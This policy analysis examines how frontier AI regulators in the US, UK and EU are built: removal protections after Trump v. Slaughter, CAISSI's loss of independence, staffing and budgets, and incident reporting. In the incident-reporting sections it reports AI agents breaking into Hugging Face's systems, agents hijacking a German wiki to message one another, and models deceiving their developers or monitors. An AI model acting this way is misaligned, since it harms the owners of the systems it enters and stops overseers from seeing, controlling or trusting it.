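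Third, a regulator has more influence if it can publish its warnings. A minister can quietly ignore a confidential warning, but ignoring a public one is politically damaging. Finally, the regulator's power depends on who, if anyone, can overrule its decisions. Review by a court applying known rules protects companies and takes little power from the regulator. But if a politician can overrule it without giving reasons, the regulator can in effect only give advice.

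### Trump v. Slaughter

For about ninety years, Congress's standard way to protect a regulator from the president was to create a commission of several members with fixed terms, whom the president could remove only for cause, meaning misconduct or serious failure in the job. The model was the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the statute limited removal to "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of anything the statute lists.

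The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. One person cannot carry out all the laws, so other officials do it on the president's behalf. Roberts reasoned that a president who cannot remove these officials cannot answer for what they do, and voters do not know whom to blame. He also relied on history, particularly a 1789 debate in which the first Congress accepted that presidents could remove department heads.

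The main obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that upheld FTC commissioners' protection from removal. The Court then held that the commission did not exercise executive power, because its work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's. Roberts found three of the modern FTC's powers plainly executive: it writes rules with the force of law, it investigates companies and decides cases against them in-house, and it sues them in federal court. More generally, an agency that "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties exercises executive power. The Court overruled what was left of the 1935 decision.

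An effective frontier AI regulator would also exercise executive power, because approving a model, setting a binding safety standard and ordering a company to stop training are all ways of carrying out a law against a private party. Congress could still create an AI commission with members from both parties and seven-year terms, but the president could very probably fire any commissioner at will.

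Roberts answered the case for independent agencies by arguing that they are insulated from the president but not from politics, since Congress gains the influence the president loses. That is a fair description of how agencies behave, but it does little to reassure a developer that is in a dispute with the president, as Anthropic was in 2026, and whose regulator now answers to the president.

The dissenters, led by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, objected that the ruling unsettled a practice going back to 1887, and predicted chaos over the questions it left open. One is whether governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, are still protected from removal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) interprets a same-day decision, *Trump v. Cook*, as upholding that protection because of the bank's distinct history.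 The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had failed to let the governor it fired argue her case. Either way, the decision is of little use for AI, since a new regulator would have no historical link to the early national banks.

A more promising gap concerns bodies that only investigate and inform. Roberts noted that some offices have no executive power, and cited an older case about investigative powers that only help Congress legislate. Congress might therefore be able to protect the head of a body that tests frontier models and reports to Congress but cannot give companies orders. No court has ruled on such a design for AI. Its drawback is that testers with no power to compel access would again depend on developers to grant it.

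The Congressional Research Service lists other tools Congress can use, including Senate confirmation of the head, a quorum (the minimum number of members who must be present before a commission acts) and supermajority votes. On a commission balanced between the parties, a supermajority rule requires at least one minority-party member to agree. These tools work even if the president can fire every member, because they limit what the remaining members can do. They also slow the commission down, which is a serious problem if it must stop a dangerous model within hours. Congress could reserve the supermajority for slower decisions, such as changing a safety standard, and let the chair issue temporary emergency orders.

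Thomas concludes from the ruling that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency to another, and that the choice should depend on expertise and fit. He is right that the difference in independence has shrunk, but he goes slightly too far, because a commission with a quorum and a supermajority rule would still be harder for a president to direct than a single under secretary. Thomas looks for independence outside government, in a private body whose board the president cannot fire. The ruling has also made the White House a stronger coordinator than SCSP expected in 2023, when it warned that a White House office would have limited ability to guide independent agencies.

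Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, pointed out that if Congress regrets giving broad powers to an agency the president now controls, it will probably need enough votes to override a veto to take them back. Legislators who write an AI law should therefore assume that a president they distrust will one day direct the regulator.

How far the ruling reaches below top officials is less clear. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language is exceptionally broad and does not exempt civil service protections, though other precedents still support them. This could matter a great deal for an AI regulator, because technical staff write the findings that an administration may not like.

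### CAISSI under three names

The US testing center never had the kind of protection that the Court struck down. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. No statute set out its duties, so officials could change them at will. Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it had become CAISSI.

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director in April 2026. The White House forced him out four days later, and some officials attributed this to its feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, as SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab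 resigns after three months* also reports, and was still in that role at the start of November.

Over the same months, officials restricted what the center could make public. In May, White House officials had it take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told it to stop publishing assessments of models while they put the new executive order into effect. People familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal*, in the report that the Hindustan Times carried, that some officials took this as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. The center kept testing models internally. In August, members of Congress began asking why the assessments were no longer being published, and the center had not resumed publishing them by November 8.

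Control then moved closer to the president. In about April, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage the center jointly with him, a senior Commerce official told The Information, whose report CNA summarized in October. The administration now planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported, based on accounts from two unnamed former government officials, that officials at the center had been asked to answer informally to a White House office.

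Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that working near Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

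There is a serious case that being closer to the White House would give CAISI more influence. In June the center was at some distance from the White House and apparently had little say over Fable and Mythos. UK AISI is closer to the head of government, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer judges the institute to have more influence across government than CAISI, although neither has regulatory powers. The safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

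But UK AISI still publishes, and in August it reported that agents had misbehaved in its own tests. The American center moved closer to power after officials had stopped its reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the White House follows, ignores or rewrites its findings. Accounts of the June letter, for example, differ. Kessler, the head of the export bureau, pointed Congress to the center's evaluation of the risk, whereas Transformer reported that the center's evaluations have little influence. A published assessment, even with the dangerous details removed, would have helped show who was right. So far, there is more evidence that the center has lost independence than that it has gained influence. That could change if the center starts publishing again and officials visibly act on its work.

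Congress could make the center harder to abolish by passing either of two bills. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's current duties into law and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have had the commerce secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Neither bill would make the director's job more secure, because under a long-standing legal principle the official who appoints someone can normally remove them unless a statute provides otherwise.

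A legal duty to publish each assessment within a fixed time would probably do more. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies work, and a duty to publish looks much like one. A president could still fire a director over an embarrassing assessment, but the next director would have the same duty to publish.

### The EU AI Office

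The European Union also put its regulator inside the executive. The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 as part of its department for digital policy, and the Office has no legal personality. Under the AI Act, the Commission alone enforces the rules for providers of general-purpose models. It does so through the Office, but the Commission itself imposes any fines.

Formally, the Office is hardly more independent than CAISSI. The Commission appoints the Office's head and can overrule its staff, and the Office is funded from the EU budget, which the European Parliament and the member governments set. It also has a conflict of interest similar to the Commerce Department's, since it is supposed to promote the development and use of AI in Europe as well.

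The main difference is who controls the Office. Commissioners may not take instructions from any national government, and no single leader has the authority over them that a US president has over a cabinet secretary. Parliament can dismiss the Commission, but only as a whole and by a two-thirds majority. A statute also sets the Office's duties, so no commissioner can change them by renaming the Office or changing who it reports to. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model. Companies can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

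This protection does not rule out political pressure. A commissioner who fears a trade dispute with Washington could let an investigation of an American developer stall, and the Office's staff could not open a case in their own name. The protection works better against a sudden takeover like the one CAISSI went through than against a commissioner's reluctance to act.

### States, nations and the European Union

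The basic argument for regulating a frontier model at the highest level available is that the model is the same in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels. Testing it once is cheaper than testing it fifty times, few people know how to do it, and some of the tests need classified information that a national government holds. A national regulator can also negotiate with other countries. The argument is even stronger for the EU, where most member states would have little leverage over a foreign developer on their own.

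American states have regulated frontier AI because Congress has not. Tam's *United States* describes their laws. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut chose a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

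California relies on existing offices rather than a new agency. Developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue violators. New York created an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which has long regulated banks and insurers, and also left lawsuits to its attorney general. None of these bodies is an obvious place to find frontier AI expertise. But voters in both states elect their attorneys general, and no president can fire them, so after *Slaughter* the states are the easiest place to find an enforcer of AI law who does not answer to the White House.

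This independence has limits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Congress can also override state laws. State officials cannot see classified test results or readily act against a model that a company runs elsewhere. Industry's usual complaint, that fifty states will write fifty different laws, is weaker for frontier models than for most products. CSIS sees signs of a consensus around requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, and where the laws agree, one document can satisfy several of them. The burden will grow if states begin to demand their own tests or approvals.

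The EU divides the work by subject. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most of the AI systems that others build on those models, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The national authorities know the local employers and can investigate in the local language. The Obernolte–Trahan draft drew a similar line for the United States. For three years, it would have barred state laws on how developers build models while leaving the states free to regulate how people use AI.

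This division is hard to maintain in practice because a fault in a model shows up in the products built on it. Suppose a hiring program rejects applicants unfairly because of how a developer trained the underlying model. The national authority investigating the program may have no access to the developer's records. Under the AI Act, the authority can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which can then enforce access to the information. An American state that asked CAISI for the same help would get only what the developer had agreed to share, because the center has no power to demand more.

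## Expertise, pay and budgets

The EU AI Office can demand a developer's records, but it needs staff who can read them and notice what is missing. Political scientists call a government's ability to carry out its decisions state capacity, and they distinguish it from the right to make those decisions. In a well-known version of this distinction from the 1980s, the sociologist Michael Mann called what rulers may do without negotiating with the rest of society "despotic power", and what a state can get done across its territory "infrastructural power". Capacity usually takes years of hiring and spending to build, even though a legislature can create authority in one vote.

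A frontier AI regulator needs people who have trained or tested large models, and a budget steady enough to keep them. It also needs computers to run the models, in a facility secure enough to hold a developer's weights. Its findings have to reach someone who will act on them, which depends partly on the regulator's authority. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend). Yet nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the center. UK AISI at least works with agencies that can use its results, such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

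### Three bodies compared

Press reports put the American center's annual budget at either $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether they count a loan. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer gets $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan that the center received from a federal technology fund and is spreading over two years. The lower figure is a better guide for planning because the loan runs out.

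Comparisons with Britain also differ because they use different figures for the center's budget. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), the center gets about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, while Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the center's funding. The first ratio is based on $10 million for the center and the second on $15 million, so both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI's initial £100 million ($135 million), reported in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (September 2025), was not an annual budget.

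Staff totals for the European AI Office need more care because they include units that promote robotics and socially useful AI. The German legislator Axel Voss counted about 85 people in the Office around the end of 2024, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff by mid-2026, with over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*).

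Other counts of the people who supervise frontier models are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 in late July. *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, from the Croatian site tportal, gave 37, drawing on Politico. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish business outlet Dagens PS, included a researcher's estimate of about 35. These counts probably cover much the same team, at different dates or with different views of who does supervisory work.

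It is less clear how many more are coming. On July 31 the Associated Press reported that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" who would monitor AI companies. That number is so close to the size of the existing unit that it may describe the same people. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the Commission separately advertised for about 40 contract staff to join during 2027, if the budget allows. These would include lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technologists, mainly in two units. Adding these figures together would therefore not show that the EU has more than a hundred people examining frontier models.

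*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) provides the most useful pay comparison, converting base salaries for senior technical jobs into dollars.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | $10m a year, plus about $5m a year from a two-year loan (2026) | Roughly $80–90m a year, implied by comparisons with CAISSI (2026) | €46.5m ($55m), period not stated (2025) | FedScoop, Transformer, ABC News, Transformer on the EU |
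| Total staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's (mid-2026), so probably under 85 | About 250 (August 2025) | About 145 (August 2026) | Transformer, Transformer on the UK, Dagens PS |
| Staff on frontier models | No separate count | About 90 technical staff (August 2025) | About 35 to just over 40 (2026) | Transformer, Dagens PS, Pisonero Hernández |
| Senior technical base pay | No comparable figure | $126,000–175,000 | $52,000–109,000 | Gardhouse and colleagues |
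| Nationality | Ordinarily US citizens, the general rule for the federal civil service | Nearly all nationalities for many technical roles | EU citizens only | Transformer on the UK, European Commission |

### Why hiring is hard

A regulator and a frontier developer want the same few people, and the developer can pay several times as much. Gardhouse and colleagues found that senior technical experts in the European offices of leading AI companies earn base salaries of $241,000 to $422,000, and sometimes over $724,000, not counting shares. Even METR, a private organization that evaluates frontier models, offers research engineers between $200,000 and $340,000. EU officials pay very little tax, so the gap in take-home pay is smaller than these figures suggest, but still large. The Office also lost at least two staff to the UK government's AISI in 2025.

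Some obstacles to hiring in Brussels have little to do with money. Successful applicants to the European Commission's 2026 call get one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years at most. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standardized entry test. They had to express interest by September 8 for jobs that open at various times in 2027, and even an interview invitation does not commit the Commission to hiring them. A machine-learning engineer with another offer is unlikely to wait. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told Transformer that potential hires had taken other jobs while their applications were being processed.

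The citizenship rule leaves a small pool of candidates, because many of Europe's AI experts go to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris. The Office is also under pressure to balance its staff among 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any written rule requires this and thinks it is more likely an unspoken political wish.

These problems reached the top of the safety unit, which had no permanent head for about a year and a half, from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, while it was preparing to supervise the world's leading AI companies. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked on telecoms policy and roaming prices. tportal points out that he had no direct experience in AI safety. That may matter less than it seems if he can get decisions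 through the Commission and leave the technical judgments to colleagues such as Simon Möller, who came from Google.

The British government deliberately set up UK AISI outside many of these constraints. It can pay above ordinary civil-service rates and recruit from abroad, and it has priority access to national supercomputers. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that freedom from bureaucracy let it act like "great startups within government". It hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

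The British example applies only partly, because UK AISI has no AI law to enforce. Its researchers can spend their time on research, which is presumably what attracted many of them, while the EU Office has to keep case files that will stand up in court. An enforcement body could still copy UK AISI's pay and open recruitment, because most of the people who test models do not need to sign legal decisions.

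White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the center should bring in talented people for "tours of duty", meaning limited periods in government. This suits a field in which technical knowledge goes out of date quickly. But some testers will expect to work next for a company whose model they are testing, so the center would need firm rules on conflicts of interest. The White House's removal of Collin Burns after four days is also unlikely to have encouraged other researchers to leave a lab for the center.

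### What more capacity would cost

The smallest proposal before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorize $20 million a year for the center, double its appropriation. The House science committee unanimously approved the bill in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An authorization only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. With the full $20 million, the center would have about a quarter of UK AISI's implied budget.

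The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million a year, the sum in his earlier draft with Lori Trahan. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying he could not yet know exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported it. Transformer's sources attribute the lower figure to a House procedural rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million.

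The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* offers a more detailed plan. It proposes an enlarged center, "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff, special hiring powers and higher pay scales. The center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The memo also calls for a five-year authorization, with an independent review after three years.

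The setup cost is high partly because the center would need a secure place to run models. Some tests require the full weights, and a government that stores them becomes a target for any state that wants to steal them. Other tests involve government secrets, such as nuclear weapons design. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, far fewer than the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Protecting the chips is harder, because the core facility would have to withstand attacks by foreign intelligence services and have no connection to outside networks. Without such a facility, the risk of theft would be too high for the center to hold model weights, however many experts it hired.

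The memo aimed for full operation by early 2027 and warned that work on the facility had to begin immediately. Congress then left the appropriation at $10 million for fiscal 2026, so that date now looks unachievable. The EU has a similar problem. Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear plan for how the AI Office will get the computing it needs, and note that renting from commercial cloud providers could be risky for sensitive tests. Some of these providers also develop frontier models, so a regulator could end up renting from a company it oversees.

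The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models proposed 100 people in the safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the AI Act. The Commission's current plans fall well short, since the safety unit would have only about 80 people even if it received all 40 advertised posts. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that works on EU AI policy, also wants competitive pay and secure contracts, without which new posts may stay vacant.

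### Whether a small unit is enough

A frontier regulator could reasonably be kept small. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas bank supervisors oversee thousands of firms, so a few dozen people could get to know each company well. Skill probably also matters more than headcount, because someone who has trained a large model will see gaps in a developer's account that a large team of generalists would miss. CAISSI's good reputation on a tiny budget somewhat supports this view.

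The estimates for Europe are much higher. Dagens PS reports, without attributing the number, that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. These estimates are rough, some come from people who want stricter enforcement, and they do not all cover the same jobs. The drafters' figure of 100 for the safety unit alone is the closest comparison with the 35 to 40 people there now.

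The weak point in the case for a small unit is that the workload depends on more than the number of companies, since each company releases several models and each model needs testing for several kinds of danger. METR employs 30 people and concentrates almost entirely on the risks of frontier models acting as agents. The AI Office must also consider biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the manipulation of the public. Developers must run their own tests, so the Office does not have to run every test itself, but it has to know enough about each subject to tell a good test from a poor one. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act also gave it work on AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model.

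Enforcement also requires staff. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. That team was larger and could draw on years of experience in competition cases, yet none of its early proceedings led to a fine in the first year. A developer facing a penalty of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover can afford to contest every technical finding.

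The AI Act's panel of independent scientists eases the shortage somewhat. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, its 60 members serve two-year terms and will work on subjects including evaluation methods and systemic risks. The Office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. But Christoph thinks the pool of qualified outsiders is even smaller than the Office's own unit, so hiring outside experts would partly mean competing for the same people.

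A unit of 35 or 40 people seems large enough to read developers' reports and question developers about the weakest parts, but too small to run a contested investigation of one company while monitoring the others. A testing center with no enforcement duties could stay smaller if it examined only a few models and a few dangers.

### What money does not fix

More staff and money would not settle the measurement problem that Nguyen and colleagues raised. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that a safety evaluation contains decisions as well as measurements. A developer has to decide what "safe" means, what result would be conclusive and when to stop testing. The AI Act does not require developers to disclose these as decisions. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, the code of practice lets developers choose methods they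 consider "appropriate" or "state of the art", as long as they justify the choice. Stricter rules would help only up to a point, because there is often no settled method for them to require.

Test results depend on how hard the tester tries. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by UK AISI, which found that models succeed more often at hacking tasks when the tester lets them use more computing power. A failed attempt may therefore mean only that the tester stopped too soon. More money helps, but the regulator still won't know how much computing power a determined criminal or a foreign government would use.

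Results also carry over poorly from one setting to another. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its own office, where an improved version did much better than the first. The improved version then ran a vending business at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The stakes were trivial, but a regulator that had approved the system based on its performance at Anthropic would have misjudged how it behaved among different people a few weeks or months later.

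Proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability is especially hard. Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 could not rule out that the model might help a novice make a biological weapon, so the company added safeguards. Anthropic could do this as a precaution because the product was its own, but a regulator that blocked a competitor's model on the same evidence would have to explain to a court why that evidence was enough and why it had let other models through.

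The methods are not mature, so a regulator has to help invent them and cannot staff itself mostly with inspectors who apply them. The Federation of American Scientists memo accordingly assigns 40% to 60% of the enlarged center's staff to technical research. This makes staffing more expensive, because the researchers who can develop new tests are the people developers most want to hire.

In the meantime, Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices that go into safety evaluations, which would make those choices visible without requiring developers to choose in any particular way. Officials could then see, for example, that one company had stopped testing much earlier than another and ask why, though they could not tell from the taxonomy which company was right. The approach is cheap and would suit a small office.

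### Using AI to regulate AI

Regulators could also give some of the work to AI systems. In July, for example, Anthropic searched far more test records than the EU's safety unit could read by hand. A model could sort such records, flag unusual ones and compare a developer's report with its earlier promises. But officials would still need the expertise to check the model's work.

Nicholas Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that governments already have experience overseeing experts. Legislatures give power to agencies that know more than they do and may drift from the purpose the law gave them, and judges who aren't experts either review the agencies' decisions. Administrative law, the body of rules that governs agencies, has developed ways to keep control under those conditions.

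In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle", a statement of its task clear enough to guide and limit it. Caputo would likewise give an AI system specific, limited jobs. Some decisions, such as where to set the most critical risk thresholds, might stay off limits to it unless people direct them closely. Courts also require an agency to consider the whole record and give its true reasons, and they reject justifications invented afterwards. Judges can enforce this without knowing whether the decision was the best one. Agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and take account of public comments, and an AI system that helped write rules would also have to answer the public's objections.

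Caputo applies this to deciding when a model needs a full safety evaluation. An AI system could study the evidence on capabilities and outside threats and propose a threshold, following clear guidance and recording its reasons. A named official would then accept or reject the proposal and be responsible for the result. This could save a regulator short of experts a great deal of research.

The requirement to give reasons is the least reliable part of the analogy. A court can order an agency to hand over its files and can question its officials, and an official who lies can lose a career. A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any conclusion without risking a penalty. Caputo hopes that interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and monitoring of its written reasoning might eventually reveal more about a model's motives than courts can learn about an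 official's. Until those methods are dependable, a regulator would do better to have people recheck a random sample of the model's work, including cases it classified as harmless.

Human sign-off on AI recommendations adds little if officials don't read what they approve, which may happen when one official has 200 recommendations to approve by Friday. Sign-off works only if the regulator keeps enough skilled staff to question the AI's recommendations and reject bad ones. AI may therefore reduce the number of experts a regulator needs, but it cannot replace them all.

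The regulator would also have to choose whose model to use. The companies it oversees make the most capable ones, and officials could hardly rely on a developer's model to assess that developer's safety report. They could use a rival's model, though the rival also has an interest in the outcome, or they could run several models and have a person examine the cases where the results differ.

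## How the regulator learns what developers are doing

Expert staff can judge only the information that reaches them. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for an overseer to get it. They were writing about the US Congress, which critics accused of neglecting its oversight of federal agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress itself checks a sample of an agency's work for violations. With a "fire alarm", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to check on the agency, and investigates when they complain. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress had sensibly chosen fire alarms, because with patrols it would spend a lot of time on agencies that had done nothing wrong and could still miss violations outside the sample.

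The distinction also applies to a regulator overseeing companies, but an alarm needs someone who notices the trouble and knows where it came from. With frontier AI, there may be nobody outside the developer who can do both. In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model was behind them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified the model as its own the following week. Until then, a regulator would not have known which developer to question.

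### Registers and published safety frameworks

A regulator has to know which models exist before it can monitor them. In July 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models with a national government before deploying them in that country. Each developer would disclose the model's size, the computing and data used to train it, the sources of the data, the tests the developer had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. It would not have to meet any safety standard. Hadfield would keep this information confidential to the government, whose experts could then compare developers in a way that no single company can.

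Registration would require a statute with penalties for false or incomplete entries, but customers would do much of the enforcing. A business buying a model would have to confirm that it was registered, much as an employer checks that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. China already registers algorithms and chatbots, while Hadfield found no register specifically for AI in the United States.

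The EU has something close to a register, because developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This timing is better for the regulator than that in Hadfield's proposal, where the duty begins when a developer wants to deploy a model, so a model meant only for internal use might never appear on the register.

The regulator can learn what a company intends to do from its published safety framework. California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what they do if it is, and how they protect unreleased weights. They must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The law also requires a report with each new model that summarizes the risk assessments and the extent to which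 outside evaluators took part (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

A framework mainly helps employees and researchers raise the alarm, since it gives them a written promise to compare with what the company does. It is weak evidence that the company keeps the promise. A large developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework, but someone has to notice the breach. Developers may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years, but the law doesn't require them to show it to an official.

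### Incident reports in California and the EU

Incident-reporting laws require developers to tell the regulator when something goes wrong. These reports can reveal what nobody else could know, such as that a model tricked the system monitoring it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding which incidents need an urgent response, tests them on ten incidents and compares them with the rules in California and the EU. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* covers the EU reporting duty.

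| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay" |
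| Must harm have occurred? | Yes, except in some cases where a model deceives its developer | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights |
| Near misses | No general duty | No general duty |
| Small incidents with one cause | Assessed one at a time | Assessed one at a time |
| Sources | AGORA, Gomez and colleagues | Mishcon de Reya, Gomez and colleagues |

Under either law, the developer first decides whether a reportable incident has happened. SB 53 leaves the most room for judgment in its one category that does not require harm. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around its controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that a clause like this determines whether the state learns of an event before anyone is hurt.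 New York has adopted the same definition for its RAISE Act.

The harm requirement is even more limiting. Under SB 53, a developer whose model weights are stolen must report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. (The law's whistleblower rules use a wider definition that includes property damage.) Yet the developer would probably know about the theft but not the harm, because the thief would be using the model somewhere else. Gomez and colleagues would require immediate reports of theft of weights, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control by the developer, whether or not harm has followed. They take the idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report any case of smallpox.

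The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the present rules leave out. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, finds it "far from clear" that the incident had to be reported in California, New York or Illinois. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably fell outside the EU's reporting rules too, because the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but it may have done so without being required to.

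Another OpenAI filing shows the problem with a vague deadline. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI reported this to the Commission, whose spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company met its duty to report without undue delay. The EU's code of practice sets more specific deadlines for companies that sign it.

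Assessing incidents one at a time can also understate their combined harm. At its peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour. Gomez and colleagues would rate a single image as moderate harm and the whole episode as severe or worse. EU financial rules already require banks to add up computer failures that share a root cause. A similar rule for AI would be fairly easy to write, because developers can usually tell when many complaints concern the same weakness.

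Near misses are harder to regulate. Aviation investigators study them without assigning blame, which encourages people to come forward. But frontier developers run hundreds of thousands of tests, and if they had to report every odd action, a small office would receive more reports than it could handle. Gomez and colleagues propose a short list of events that developers should always report, which seems manageable. Developers could report less serious near misses in a periodic summary, with no penalty for what it reveals.

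A report is also more useful if the regulator can follow up on it. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports it receives but gives it no power to demand further documents or test the model, while the EU's AI Office can do both. Sharing is a weakness in Europe too, because reports on general-purpose models and reports on high-risk products go to different authorities. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

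### Whistleblowers and complaints

An employee can tell the regulator about an incident that managers decided not to report. Employees also know things that aren't written down, such as whether a safety team objected to a release. To get this information, the government needs a law against retaliation, because an employee who speaks up risks losing a well-paid job.

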